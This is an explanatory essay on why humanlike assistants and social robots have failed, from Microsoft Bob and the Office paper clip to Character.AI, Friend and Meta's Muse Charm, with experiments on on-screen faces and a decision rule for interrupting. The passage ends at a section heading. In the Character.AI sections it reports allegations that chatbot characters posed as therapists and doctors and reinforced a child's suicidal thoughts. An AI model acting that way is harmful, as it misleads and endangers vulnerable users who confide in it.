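# Why embodied, humanlike assistants have repeatedly failed, and what this implies for AI companions

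## What these assistants are and what counts as failure

A personified assistant is software that helps with tasks and appears to the user as a character with a name, a face or a personality. Microsoft brought the idea to home computers in 1995 with Bob, a program in which cartoon characters guided people around an illustrated house, and soon afterwards added an animated paper clip to Office. Other companies built social robots, whose main function is to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression. Households could buy one from 1999, when Sony released the robot dog Aibo. Companies stopped selling most of the products that followed, or owners stopped using them.

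AI companions, the newest group, are AI products that their makers offer as company or emotional support, whether or not they also do tasks. Most now run on a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that can converse on almost any subject. The characters in Microsoft Bob, by contrast, had only the lines their designers had written.

Assistants and companions can use the same technology, but they differ in what they offer people. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents Muse as an AI agent that does tasks and projects for people. Muse has a name and a face, so it is a personified assistant. The pendant called Friend does no errands, and its adverts show people confiding personal problems to it, so it is an AI companion. Makers' labels are not always reliable, however. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, called itself an "entertainment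 platform" in court. It is a companion service, because some of its characters posed as therapists and doctors, and users told them about their mental health and their relationships.

### Face, body, voice, personality and initiative

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to a thing, or designing a thing to encourage this. Designers can encourage it in several ways, and people arguing about failed assistants tend not to distinguish between them.

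Embodiment means having a visible body, either physical (a robot) or drawn on a screen (a character). The body need not look human. Vector, a small home robot from Anki, was shaped roughly like a truck. A personality doesn't need a body either, since Character.AI's characters attracted users mainly through text. Voice is separate from both body and personality. The first Friend pendant could reply only in writing (Wright, 2026, *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant*), and the July 2026 version added a speaker. Each pendant has a single persona that the owner cannot adjust, whereas Meta lets owners of the Muse Charm, its pocket device for Muse, choose the agent's name, look and voice.

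Proactive help, meaning help or conversation that the system starts without being asked, is separate from appearance. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes an agent more proactive than typical chatbots, and in September 2026 Muse existed only in a chat window. The Charm, with an animated character on a 2-inch screen, came three months later. If its owners come to find it irritating, the cause may be the character or the unrequested suggestions. The cause is also uncertain for the Office paper clip, which had a face and interrupted people. A designer who blames the face will remove it and keep the interruptions, which may be what irritated people.

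Always-on sensors are often confused with humanlike design, but they are a hardware feature. An always-on sensor is a microphone or camera that takes in its surroundings continuously, without a command from the user. Friend has an always-on microphone. The Charm's two cameras capture images only when the owner asks or taps the screen, according to Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026). The difference matters a good deal to a bystander, a person recorded or observed by a device that someone else owns.

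### Four kinds of failure

Withdrawal from sale is the easiest kind of failure to put a date on, because the maker usually announces it. It can also affect people who already own the device. Many of these devices are cloud-dependent, meaning they need the maker's servers to work, and may stop working when those servers shut down.

Disuse, when owners stop using a product that still works, is harder to detect. It often comes at the end of a novelty effect, in which early use is high but fades once the product is no longer new. Sales figures don't show disuse because they include robots that owners no longer use, so researchers have to log use over months or visit people's homes and ask.

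People can also reject a product they have never tried. Friend's 2025 advertising campaign drew mockery, vandalism and a protest in New York. The pendant still went back on sale in 2026 at almost twice the price (The Next Web, *Friend’s AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price*, 2026). Public dislike hurts a company only if it spreads to potential buyers, and a small company may need few of them.

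A product can also fail by harming the people who keep using it. This kind of failure is easy to miss in a history of commercial flops because heavy use looks like success. With a companion, heavy use may contribute to the harm.

Character.AI was widely used but allegedly caused serious harm, so it may have failed in one sense and not the other. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) cites a notice in which state attorneys general told a bankruptcy court in October 2026 that the service had more than 20 million monthly active users. Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) gives more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, though these may include people who signed up once and left. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)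 describes a 2024 wrongful death suit alleging that the chatbots reinforced a child's suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that the company settled several lawsuits over self-harm and suicide among teenagers early in 2026, which left the allegations in those cases without a verdict.

If only withdrawn products counted as failures, Character.AI would be classed as a survivor, because its service stayed open when the company went bankrupt. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company named a buyer that had bid over $32 million and would keep the platform running, without the accounts of users under 18. The court has set a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

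### Four suspected causes

Four explanations recur in accounts of why these products fail. Users may expect too much because a face or fluent voice suggests humanlike understanding. This creates an expectation gap, the difference between what a product leads users to expect and what they find it can do. Users may also misjudge how far to trust the product, which is a failure of trust calibration, or how closely a person's reliance on a system matches its reliability. The product's appearance may repel people, most famously in the uncanny valley, the proposed drop in liking for figures that look almost human. Finally, the business model may be bad, as when a company sells a device once but has to pay for servers and staff for as long as anyone uses it.

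These explanations can be tested because they predict somewhat different failures. A repellent appearance should put people off early, before they have learned what the product can do. An expectation gap takes longer to discover and should lead people to stop using the product. Excessive trust harms people who keep using it, while a bad business model can end a product that its owners love. The explanations match these failures only loosely, though, because disappointed owners return their robots and warn their friends, so an expectation gap also leads to poor sales.

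### Why the cause is hard to establish

Jibo, a tabletop robot with a round screen for a face, cost €900 and shut down a year after it appeared on the cover of *Time* magazine in 2017, according to the Museum of Failure's exhibit page *Social Robots*. Many people blamed its price and its limited functions compared with Google's and Amazon's smart home devices. Anki's Vector cost €250, but Anki still went out of business in 2019, "despite great sales" according to the museum, which gives no sales figures. A low price was evidently not enough to save a home robot. But the two robots also differed in shape, functions and manufacturer, so comparing them doesn't show how much Jibo's price hurt it. The museum also suggests that both robots failed because buyers expect such products to work perfectly and cost almost nothing, and because the fun wears off.

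Even comparing successive versions of one product seldom isolates the effect of a single change. When Friend returned in 2026, it had gained a voice, its price had risen from $129 to $249, and keeping its memories for longer than 30 days cost $9.99 a month. If sales change, nobody will be able to tell whether the voice or the higher cost was responsible.

A second difficulty is that the fullest account of a closure usually comes from the people who ran the company, after the event and with something still at stake. Character.AI's own explanation, in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), is "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", which places the causes mostly outside the company. Its court application, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), was more specific, naming high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities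 and regulatory engagement". The attorneys general, who want conditions on the sale, instead emphasize safety risks that they say the company knew about.

These accounts may well be compatible, because one cause can lead to another. Users confided in the characters, some of them allegedly came to harm, their families sued, and the cost of the suits fell on a business that was already expensive to run. Whether one attributes the failure to misplaced trust or to a bad business model depends on which of these events one emphasizes. Much of the disagreement about why products failed probably arises in this way, because one side names the last event before the end and the other names something that happened years earlier.

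Failed products get more attention than surviving ones, and the Museum of Failure collects them on purpose. In the podcast episode *Why do all social robots fail in the market?*, Bartneck, a researcher on human-robot interaction, recalls noticing that almost all the robots in a textbook he had co-written had failed commercially, so that the book "had become an obituary". The "all" in the title is stronger than his "almost all", and he adds that Aibo and Jibo both came back after they had failed. Textbooks also favour robots old enough for researchers to have studied them, and few gadgets of any kind stay on sale that long.

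A high failure rate among personified products does little to prove that the character is to blame until it is compared with the rate for faceless devices from equally young companies. Humane's AI Pin, a badge that people wore on their clothes and spoke to, had no face or persona, and it lasted less than a year. *Muse Charm* (Tsai, 2026) lists an earlier post on its discontinuation from February 2025. Very new products make the failure rate look too low. The Muse Charm, for example, reached buyers on 3 December 2026 and has not had time to fail.

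Experiments avoid some of these problems because a researcher can show one group a program with a face and another group the same program without it, then attribute any difference to the face. But most such experiments end within an hour, before a novelty effect can wear off, and none can show a company running out of money. Product histories cover those longer periods, but many possible causes are present at once. The order of events can help separate them. If a later generation of products removed a suspected cause and people abandoned those products anyway, that cause is somewhat less likely to explain the failures.

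### The main products, 1995 to 2026

Prices are those at launch unless the entry gives a later one.

| Product and maker | First sold | Form | Price | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, Microsoft | 1995 | Cartoon characters in a drawn house on a PC | About $100 | Withdrawn in 1996 |
| Office Assistant, Microsoft | 1997 | Animated character, by default a paper clip, inside Office | Included in Office | Off by default from 2001, removed in 2007 |
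| Aibo, Sony | 1999 | Robot dog | About $2,500 | Ended in 2006, new model in 2018 |
| Pepper, SoftBank | 2015 | Child-sized humanoid robot on wheels | ¥198,000 plus monthly fees | Production paused in 2020 |
| Cozmo and Vector, Anki | 2016 and 2018 | Palm-sized robots on tracks | $180 for Cozmo; €250 for Vector, by the Museum of Failure's figure | Anki closed in 2019 |
| Jibo, Jibo Inc. | 2017 | Tabletop robot with a round screen | €900, by the Museum of Failure's figure | Shut down in 2018, later revived, as Bartneck notes |
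| Kuri, Mayfield Robotics | 2017 (pre-orders) | Small wheeled home robot | About $700 | Cancelled in 2018 |
| Moxie, Embodied | 2020 | Robot for children | $1,499, later $799 | Maker announced its closure in December 2024 |
| Character.AI, Character Technologies | 2022 | Chat service with invented characters | Free, with an optional subscription | Bankrupt in October 2026, still running, sale awaiting court approval |
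| AI Pin, Humane | 2024 | Badge with voice control, no character | $699 plus $24 a month | Discontinued in February 2025 |
| Friend, Friend | 2025 | Pendant with an always-on microphone | $129, then $249 | On sale, relaunched in July 2026 |
| Muse Charm, Meta | 2026 | Pocket device with an animated character | $299 | On sale in the US since 3 December 2026 |

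## Microsoft Bob and the Office Assistant, 1995 to 2007

Bob and the Office Assistant grew out of a finding from psychology. In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, who taught communication at Stanford University, found that people apply social rules, such as politeness, to ordinary computers. Microsoft's designers concluded that software with a character would feel more natural than menus and dialog boxes. In January 1995 the Stanford News press release *Social science research influences computer product design* presented Bob as an application of Stanford research and named both men.

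### The politeness experiment

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the best-known of these experiments, which dates from 1994. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) Thirty Stanford students each took a short lesson from a computer. It showed them 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test, told them all that they had got eight answers right, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the lesson on adjectives such as "competent" and "friendly", ten of them on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in the next room, and ten on paper.

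People tend to judge someone more kindly when that person asks for the verdict than when a third party does, and the students treated the computer the same way. Those who answered on the machine that had taught them averaged 5.6 on an index of favourable ratings, against 4.5 for those who went next door to answer. Their ratings also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. The program had no face or voice and never called itself "I", and the students used computers daily, so Nass and Reeves argued that the response was automatic and did not depend on believing that a computer has feelings.

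Alan Cooper, a software designer who helped create the programming tool Visual Basic, accepted the research but thought Microsoft had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. If people already respond socially to a plain computer, it doesn't need a face to get that response. Adding one gives people a second character, which distracts them from the program they were already dealing with. The politeness experiment can't settle this disagreement, because no version of the lesson had a face. Researchers were only beginning to compare programs with and without faces.

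The finding now looks less secure. Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people at a Dutch university, and both groups averaged 5.7. Her explanation is that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, and a computer that commented on its user's performance was very new in 1994. But the original comparison had only ten people in each group, so it may have exaggerated the effect or found one by chance. Heyselaar also suggests that people today may assume all computers share data, in which case her participants may have been polite on both machines. Consistent with this, both her groups scored about as high as the polite group of 1994, though raw scores collected 28 years apart in different countries are a poor basis for comparison.

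If the effect depends on novelty, it should still appear with newer technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) makes that argument for language models, which also give far more social cues than a 1994 desktop computer did. In *One size fits all?* (2026), however, participants did not show robots the consideration that people show other humans. Microsoft's starting belief was reasonable in 1995, but the evidence for it was thin and concerned politeness. Nass and Reeves had not shown that people would find a computer with a character easier to use.

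### Bob

Microsoft had a real problem to solve, because many new PC owners found the machines baffling. SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, from a society of historians of computing, notes that the share of American households with a PC rose from 23% to 37% between 1993 and 1997. Steven Sinofsky, a Microsoft executive who worked on Office, recalls in his online memoir, *Hardcore Software*, that buying a computer often meant signing up for evening classes.

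Microsoft Bob replaced the Windows desktop with an illustrated house. A cartoon dog guided people as they clicked on a pad of paper to write a letter or on a chequebook to manage their money. Bob also had sample letters, including a complaint to an airline about lost luggage, and filled in the airline's address from a built-in list.

Microsoft showed Bob to great fanfare in January 1995 and put it on sale in March. Technical reviewers disliked the cartoon layer on top of Windows. Adults found Bob's cartoon house belittling, according to SIGCIS, and they kept running into ordinary Windows underneath it. Microsoft withdrew the product in 1996. Because Bob changed almost everything about using a PC at once, its failure is weak evidence about the characters in particular. Sinofsky's team blamed the all-enclosing house but kept the idea of a character, which they put in a corner of the Office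 programs.

### How Lumière decided when to help

The Office team wanted the software behind the character to act like the colleague everyone asks for help with Word. Microsoft Research had been working on something similar since 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) describes a prototype for Excel that estimated what a person was trying to do and whether they wanted help.

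They first tested whether human experts could do this. Volunteers worked on spreadsheet tasks while an expert in another room watched a copy of their screen and typed advice, which the volunteers believed came from an experimental program. The experts could work out people's goals, but often only after a period of confusion, and their wrong guesses did harm. Volunteers took bad advice seriously even though they thought the system was experimental. When they tried an irrelevant feature the expert had suggested, the expert took this as proof of a correct guess and gave more bad advice. This is an early case of poor trust calibration, and it arose from typed text alone.

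To let the prototype track what the user was doing, the researchers worked with the Excel team on a special version of Excel that reported which menus the user visited, which dialog boxes they opened or closed, and which cells or charts they selected. Lumière combined these events into patterns that the human experts had found informative, such as wandering through several menus, undoing a command right after giving it, or stopping suddenly after a burst of work.

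Each pattern changed the estimated probability that the user wanted help. Lumière calculated this with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, which experts had supplied for about 40 common problems with Excel. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that a user wants help at 10% of moments, and that people pause at 60% of the moments when they want help and at 20% of other moments. After a pause, the probability that the user wants help is

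(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

A pause is weak evidence because people also stop to answer the phone. Now suppose that the user has been searching through menus as well, which people do at 50% of the moments when they want help and at 5% of other moments. If the two signs are otherwise unrelated, the probability rises to

(0.25 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.05) ≈ 0.77

Lumière gave old evidence less weight than new evidence, and the experts set how fast each type of evidence lost weight. It also kept a lasting record of the tasks each user had completed and used it to estimate their skill. If the user typed a question, Lumière considered the words together with the user's recent actions.

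Finally, the system compared the probability that the user wanted help with a threshold the user had set. If the probability was higher, a small window opened with suggestions. In the paper's example, this happens after someone searches several menus, selects the entire spreadsheet and pauses. Users could make these offers more or less frequent with a control in the window. If they ignored the window, it showed a short apology, closed, and did not reopen until the likely help topics changed.

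### What Microsoft left out

The Office Assistant reached customers in January 1997 with an animated character and much less of this reasoning. According to Horvitz and colleagues, it covered up to thousands of goals in each Office program, but with shallower models. It kept no lasting record of the user and did not estimate their skill. It considered only a few simple, recent actions, and it did not combine them with the words of the user's question. The Office team also left out the part that decided when to offer help, so the model's suggestions appeared only when the user asked for them.

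This can be reconciled with the paper clip's reputation for interrupting by looking at where the interruptions came from. Sinofsky describes a fixed trigger the team added to Word: when someone opened a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the clip appeared and remarked that they seemed to be writing a letter. Anyone who accepted its help got a complicated series of forms with options that mostly went unused. Sinofsky calls this trigger "really the mistake". The team also made the character deliver Office's routine messages, including the question of whether to save a file, so people saw its face whenever they had to respond to the software.

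Accounts differ on why the Assistant contained so little of Lumière, and each side has an obvious interest in its own version. Horvitz and colleagues list the omissions without explaining them, and describe the release as a first phase. Sinofsky says the technique wasn't good enough, because Office had too many commands and too many possible choices at any moment. This is plausible, since the prototype had handled only about 40 problems in a single program. He also mentions severe limits on memory and disk space, though in connection with the animation. A few years later, as Sinofsky recalls it, the researcher who had contributed the probability methods told *The Economist* that the Assistant failed because the Office team had used too little of the technology. Sinofsky was hurt, and answers that the Assistant was as much the researchers' work as his team's.

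The Assistant sometimes worked well when people asked it for help. In an earlier Microsoft blog post, *More about learning from the past*, Sinofsky recalls helping a woman at a television recording who wanted to send Christmas cards to all her contacts. The Assistant matched her question to "mail merge", a term she probably wouldn't have searched for, and she was astonished.

But Salon (1997) reported that Microsoft's publicity promised an Assistant that monitored users' work and anticipated their needs, while Horvitz told the magazine that the current version mostly guessed from keywords in their questions. The advertising and the Assistant's face therefore both helped create an expectation gap that existed from the launch.

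### A rule for interrupting

Two years later Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), set out how a program should decide whether to act without being asked. Let p be the probability that the user wants help, given what the program has observed. The program can help or wait, and the user either wants help or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. If each has a value u, the expected values of the two choices are:

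Helping: p × u(help, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(help, unwanted)

Waiting: p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

Horvitz finds the threshold by setting these equal and solving for p. The result is easier to read in terms of gains and losses. Let B be the gain from wanted help, which is u(help, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). Let C be the loss from an unwanted interruption, which is u(wait, unwanted) − u(help, unwanted). Subtracting the value of waiting from the value of helping leaves pB − (1 − p)C. The program should offer help only if this is above zero, which means

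p > C / (C + B)

With C = 6 and B = 4, the threshold is 6 / 10, or 0.6. At that probability, the expected gain (0.6 × 4) and the expected loss (0.4 × 6) are both 2.4. In the invented Excel example, a program should stay silent after the pause, when p is 0.25, and offer help after the menu search, when p is 0.77.

The threshold depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that an interruption does more harm when someone is concentrating hard. If C doubles to 12, the threshold rises to 0.75. When someone is in a hurry, going without help they want does them more harm, so B rises and the threshold falls.

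The rule shows why the paper clip could annoy people even when its guess was correct. Someone who types "Dear" and a name is almost certainly writing a letter. But p is the probability that they want help with it, and most office workers can write a letter unaided. The Lumière researchers had distinguished users' goals from their needs for this reason. The gain from an offer also shrinks with repetition. If B falls to 0.5 by the fiftieth letter while C stays at 6, the threshold is about 0.92. SIGCIS cites the Microsoft engineer Chris Pratley's remark that the Assistant was optimized for first-time use. It also kept no lasting record of each person, which made it hard to adjust.

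Horvitz also considers asking the user first. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but it is less useful than acting immediately when the user does want help. The program should therefore do nothing when the probability that the user wants help is below a lower threshold, act when it is above a higher one, and ask when it is in between. The paper clip already asked users whether they wanted help with a letter, but it still failed because it asked too often, and asked people who were unlikely to say yes.

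Horvitz tried these ideas in LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. People took longer to be ready for an offer when the message was longer, up to a point, so LookOut waited longer before making one. Users could run it with or without an animated character that spoke to them, and both versions used the same calculations. The paper reports no test of which version people preferred. Designers of today's proactive assistants face the same trade-off, but the assistants can base their guesses on far more information about the user.

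### What users disliked

Microsoft tested the Assistant heavily. By Sinofsky's account, the team ran studies in several countries and showed boards of possible characters to people in shopping malls. He recalled that participants in focus groups and behind one-way glass praised the feature more often than most people would now believe. But Roz Ho, a former Microsoft executive, remembered that most women in the focus groups thought the characters were too male and were leering at them, and that the mostly male team went ahead anyway. Both were speaking many years later, and they may have been describing different sessions. None of these sessions could show how people would feel after the Assistant had offered dozens of times to help with a letter.

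Technically skilled users reacted badly to the Assistant from the start. Some wanted to turn it off immediately, while others said it was not for them but might help beginners. Sinofsky came to see the second response as a warning too, because beginners often take advice from skilled users.

The closest thing to an independent study was Swartz's undergraduate thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip* (2003), for which he interviewed Word users at Stanford and ran an experiment with several on-screen agents. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, he wanted to know whether the concept had failed or only its implementation, and he judged the clip "almost a textbook case of what not to do". He found that people's responses depended on what they took the agent to be, whether it appeared as a character, and whether it behaved politely, and that these factors interacted.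 He also argued, in a passage quoted by The Ladders, that with a humanlike agent "users will expect more from the interface than it is capable of". This is the expectation-gap explanation. But if the three factors interact, none of them alone can fully explain the clip's failure.

*Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman and colleagues, 2019) collected 1,148 memes about the paper clip, popularly known as Clippy, from five websites. Much of the humour comes from Clippy being too clever in one way and hopeless in another. Above all, the Clippy in the memes can't tell when it is unwelcome, and it comes between users and other people. The memes are good evidence of what the public remembers but weaker evidence of what annoyed people in 1998, because their makers chose Clippy when it was already a joke, and some were also using it to criticize newer assistants.

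Users' dislike of the character can be partly separated from their dislike of its timing by when each appeared. Experienced users who rejected the Assistant on sight and women who felt that the characters were leering had not yet experienced its interruptions. They disliked its appearance or felt that it talked down to them. The irritation that SIGCIS describes among new users grew as the same suggestion kept returning, which points to timing. The uncanny valley is unlikely to explain either group's reaction, since a paper clip with eyes does not look close to human.

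Before the clip, Word advertised its letter-writing feature in a yellow bar across the top of the screen, which allows a rough comparison. Sinofsky says the team thought the clip's new trigger was acceptable because the bar already did the same job, but later decided that the trigger was too intrusive. The bar and the clip gave people much the same information, but people could ignore the bar, while the clip had a face and prompted them for an answer. SIGCIS makes a similar comparison with the red line under misspelled words, which offers unrequested help that people can look at whenever they like. These cases suggest that demanding attention did much of the harm. They don't rule out the character as a cause, because a moving face also demands attention and gave people someone to be angry with.

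Years after Clippy's launch, Microsoft still received letters from users who loved "the little guy". Nass, whose research had encouraged the approach, didn't conclude that characters were a mistake. In *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, he recalls that Microsoft asked him in 1998 for evidence that the clip could be improved. If people judge software by social rules, as he believed, they will also resent it for being rude.

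### The switch-off, and Mico

Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP in 2001 and removed it from Office 2007. The company marked the first step with a mock retirement party in San Francisco, with a press release and a blues song (Sinofsky and Chen, *Clippy*, 2019). A bad business model cannot explain this failure, because the Assistant came free with one of the most profitable products in the software industry. Sinofsky's explanation is that the need for it had faded. People who grew up with PCs did not find them frightening, and older users had hesitated mainly because they feared that one wrong command would undo hours of work.

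Microsoft returned to the idea in October 2025 with Mico, an animated blob that accompanied voice conversations with Copilot, its language-model assistant. Mico changed shape and colour in response to what people said. Windows Central (2025) reported that it was optional from the start. It appeared only in conversations that users had begun, so it avoided the paper clip's worst fault, which was appearing uninvited. The model behind it could also answer far more questions than the Office Assistant could.

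Mico lasted ten months in Copilot's voice mode. In August 2026 Microsoft began removing it from there, a few accounts at a time, and moved it to Learn Live, a tutoring feature. Microsoft's stated reason, in *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*, is that tutoring offers the character "the most room to grow". *Farewell, Mico* (Bishop, 2026) counts it among the many Microsoft characters that didn't last.

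The Next Web's *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it* (2026) links the decision to a change of management. Mustafa Suleyman had tried to set Copilot apart from its rivals through warmth and personality. Jacob Andreou, who took over in March 2026, emphasized useful work instead, when the consumer app had an estimated 38.5 million monthly users against roughly a billion for ChatGPT. According to the article, Mico is the first Microsoft character to be dropped for being unremarkable rather than embarrassing. Microsoft kept the voice and removed the face, which suggests it thought the face added little. But it was also merging two apps and retiring several features that didn't involve a character, such as group chats, and it has published no figures on how many people used Mico or turned it off.

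## Experiments on whether a face helps, from 1994

By 1994, the year before Microsoft Bob was released, researchers were publishing experiments that compared the same program with and without a face. These experiments soon became relevant to a wider dispute about how much people should leave to software.

### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab publicly debated the matter twice in early 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) prints excerpts from both debates.

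Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for programs in which people point at things on the screen, see the result at once and can undo it. He showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders with some odd lines on it. His group suspected a bug, but when they clicked on the lines they found drug raids, in which the police had brought in many young people on the same day. He doubted that anyone could have programmed software to look for a pattern like that, though a person noticed it immediately.

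Maes defended software agents, programs that learn a person's habits and interests and act on their own initiative. One of hers, Letizia, watched what someone read on the Web and looked ahead for links they might like. She argued that the Web was too disorderly to put on a chart, that most of its new users had no training, and that there were some jobs people didn't want to do themselves. She said she would not repair her own car, however good the controls were.

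Maes thought it a misconception that agents must have a human form. She said the most successful ones were "pretty much invisible". Shneiderman replied that she had once described agents as "living entities on the screen" with animated expressions. She said he was quoting her group's separate work on characters for virtual worlds. She also accepted that agents supplement good direct controls rather than replace them, and that users must be able to understand and bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" in return, accepting that software could adapt out of sight, as it does when it decides where on a disk to put a file, provided that what the user sees stays predictable.

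They still disagreed mostly about delegation and proactive help. Shneiderman was much more hostile to humanlike design. He said it deceives users, makes them anxious and takes away their sense of having done the job themselves. His evidence was a list of failed products, including Bob, and he ended by pleading with the audience to run proper studies of real people doing real tasks.

Alan Wexelblat photographed the second debate with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a sort of agent. Most of his pictures came out blurred because he didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman took this as a lesson about agents, but it complicates his case because the camera had no face. People can evidently expect too much of an automatic device even without one.

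### Early comparisons

Some of the studies Shneiderman wanted already existed. At the computer maker DEC, Walker, Sproull and Subramani (1994) had people answer a survey on a computer. Some read the questions as text, while others heard them from a synthetic talking face with a neutral or stern expression. *Agents with Faces* (Koda, 1996), a master's thesis that Maes supervised, reports that people who answered to a face took longer, wrote more comments and made fewer mistakes, and that all three effects were stronger with the stern face.

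That extra attention is useful in a survey, where the researcher wants careful answers, but could be a nuisance in a word processor. Koda also describes a 1995 experiment at Sony, in which Takeuchi and colleagues gave card players a helper that appeared as either an arrow or a synthetic face. Players found the arrow useful and reliable. They found the face fun, but it distracted them from the game, partly because they kept trying to interpret its expressions.

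Koda built a Web poker game in which computer opponents had a photographic face, a caricature, a dog's face, a smiley or no face. Poker suited the experiment because players can either study their opponents' expressions or ignore them and calculate the odds. Faces made the game more engaging. But players' impressions of a face during the game differed from people's impressions of the same face on its own, and how intelligent an opponent seemed depended on its competence, regardless of its appearance.

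In another study in Koda's review, King and colleagues asked people to judge pictures of shapes and faces. Participants attributed the most intelligence to a realistic human face that blinked. Among the faces, they attributed the least to very simple drawn ones. If both results are right, a face raises expectations at first and experience then corrects them, which is how an expectation gap would arise. People can judge a poker opponent's ability within a few hands, but someone who has bought a home robot may need weeks to discover what it can't do.

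### The persona effect

The best-known claim that a face helps came from teaching software. For *The Persona Effect* (1997), Lester, Converse and colleagues had 100 pupils, aged 12 on average, each use the program Design-A-Plant for about an hour. The pupils chose roots, stems and leaves for eight plants that had to survive in different environments, with help from Herman the Bug, a talkative and slightly rude cartoon insect.

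Each pupil was given one of five versions of Herman, which all looked and sounded the same. The fullest version could explain principles with animations, repeat principles aloud, or just tell the pupil which part to choose. Three others could each do only one of these. The last, "muted" version gave no advice on the choices that the environment affected, but it still introduced each problem, and when pupils succeeded it congratulated them and went bungee jumping.

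Pupils then answered 18 questions, mostly on five-point scales, and the average ratings ran from 3.0 to 4.6. Pupils rated even the muted Herman favorably. Lester and colleagues concluded that the mere presence of a lifelike character can greatly improve how pupils see their learning, and called this the persona effect.

The experiment could not show that, because every pupil had a Herman. Lester and colleagues proposed a follow-up without one. The pupils may have liked designing plants on a computer, or missing a lesson. Oddly, they rated the usefulness of the muted Herman's advice at 4.5, the same as for the version that gave every kind of help. Perhaps a likeable character leads people to overrate its help, which would be bad for trust calibration. Or perhaps the 12-year-olds gave high marks to everything, in which case the ratings are poor evidence of a persona effect.

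The pupils also took a 13-question test before and after. Those whose Herman explained principles improved more than those whose Herman gave only direct instructions or was muted. They all saw the same insect, so the difference must have come from the advice.

In 1998 van Mulken, André and Müller made the missing comparison by showing people computer presentations with or without an animated guide, then testing their comprehension and recall. People who had seen the guide did no better on the tests, but they found the presentations more entertaining and both the presentations and the tests less difficult.

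Lester and colleagues had hoped that a character's appeal would bring pupils back to the software, so that the benefits built up over months. Testing this requires more than a single session. *The Persona Zero-Effect* describes a controlled study in which people used a vocabulary trainer repeatedly, with or without a character, and it found no effect from the character.

In a text-editing task, too, people valued a talking head that did not clearly improve their performance. Georgia Tech's *Experiments* summarizes four studies of a realistic talking head, published between 2002 and 2007. In the second, people edited text with help from a traditional manual, a head that only responded to them, or a head that also volunteered suggestions. All three groups performed about equally well on speed, commands used and commands remembered, but the people with a head felt strongly that its help was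 valuable.

The researchers had expected the unprompted suggestions to annoy people, as the Office paper clip's had. People may have received them better because an experimenter who could see and hear the participants controlled the head remotely, so the suggestions probably came at better moments than the clip's. The participants also didn't have to deal with them over a long period, which may have helped.

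### How large the effect is

Dehn and van Mulken reviewed the early experiments in 2000 and found them few and hard to compare, because they measured different things. In a 2007 meta-analysis on humanlike faces in software, Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen described 46 studies that compared an interface with and without an on-screen character, and statistically combined the results of 25. Adding a face explained about 2.5% of the variance in the results.

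This figure is an effect size. It measures the difference that a face makes against the differences that exist between people anyway. Suppose that people rate a program out of ten, and that the average rating is 6.00 without a face and 6.64 with one. Each group's average is then 0.32 points from the overall average of 6.32. Suppose also that ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 2, which means that most people are within two points of their group's average. Variance uses squared distances, so the face contributes 0.32², or about 0.102, and the ordinary differences between people contribute 2², or 4. The face's share is

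0.102 / (0.102 + 4) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5%. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who used the version with a face would give a higher rating than a random person who used the other version about 59% of the time. With no effect at all it would be 50%. For a typical user, then, the face matters far less than their own tastes and the rest of the program. An effect of this size is also easy to miss in testing. A company that tried each version on six people would have roughly a 29% chance of seeing the faceless one come out ahead, even though the face really did help.

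The average also combines what people said in questionnaires and interviews with what they did, such as completing tasks or remembering things. Yee and colleagues found smaller effects on what people did, so the effect on performance is probably below 2.5%. It may not be zero, since later meta-analyses of on-screen tutors tend to report small gains in learning. Adding a character also made more difference than animating it more realistically, so better graphics may not make an unpopular assistant succeed.

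Foster's survey of characters that use their face and body as they talk was more favourable. In almost all of the studies, a character with appropriate non-verbal behaviour improved the interaction. Some of those studies, however, compared versions of one character with each other, so they can show that good gestures are better than bad ones but not whether having a character is better than having none. Yee and colleagues made that second comparison.

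A small average effect can hide strong reactions in opposite directions. Koda found two groups of users with opposite opinions about personified software. If a face made half of users a point happier and the other half a point unhappier, the average would not change, even though everyone would care about the decision. This favours letting people choose. In Georgia Tech's third study, people performed better when they could choose between the talking head and ordinary online help. In the fourth, people who thought they had customized their assistant formed a better impression of it, while its apparent quality made little or no difference. The fourth study's result is a little worrying, because a company could make a mediocre assistant popular by only appearing to offer a choice.

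### Robots in the room and robots on a screen

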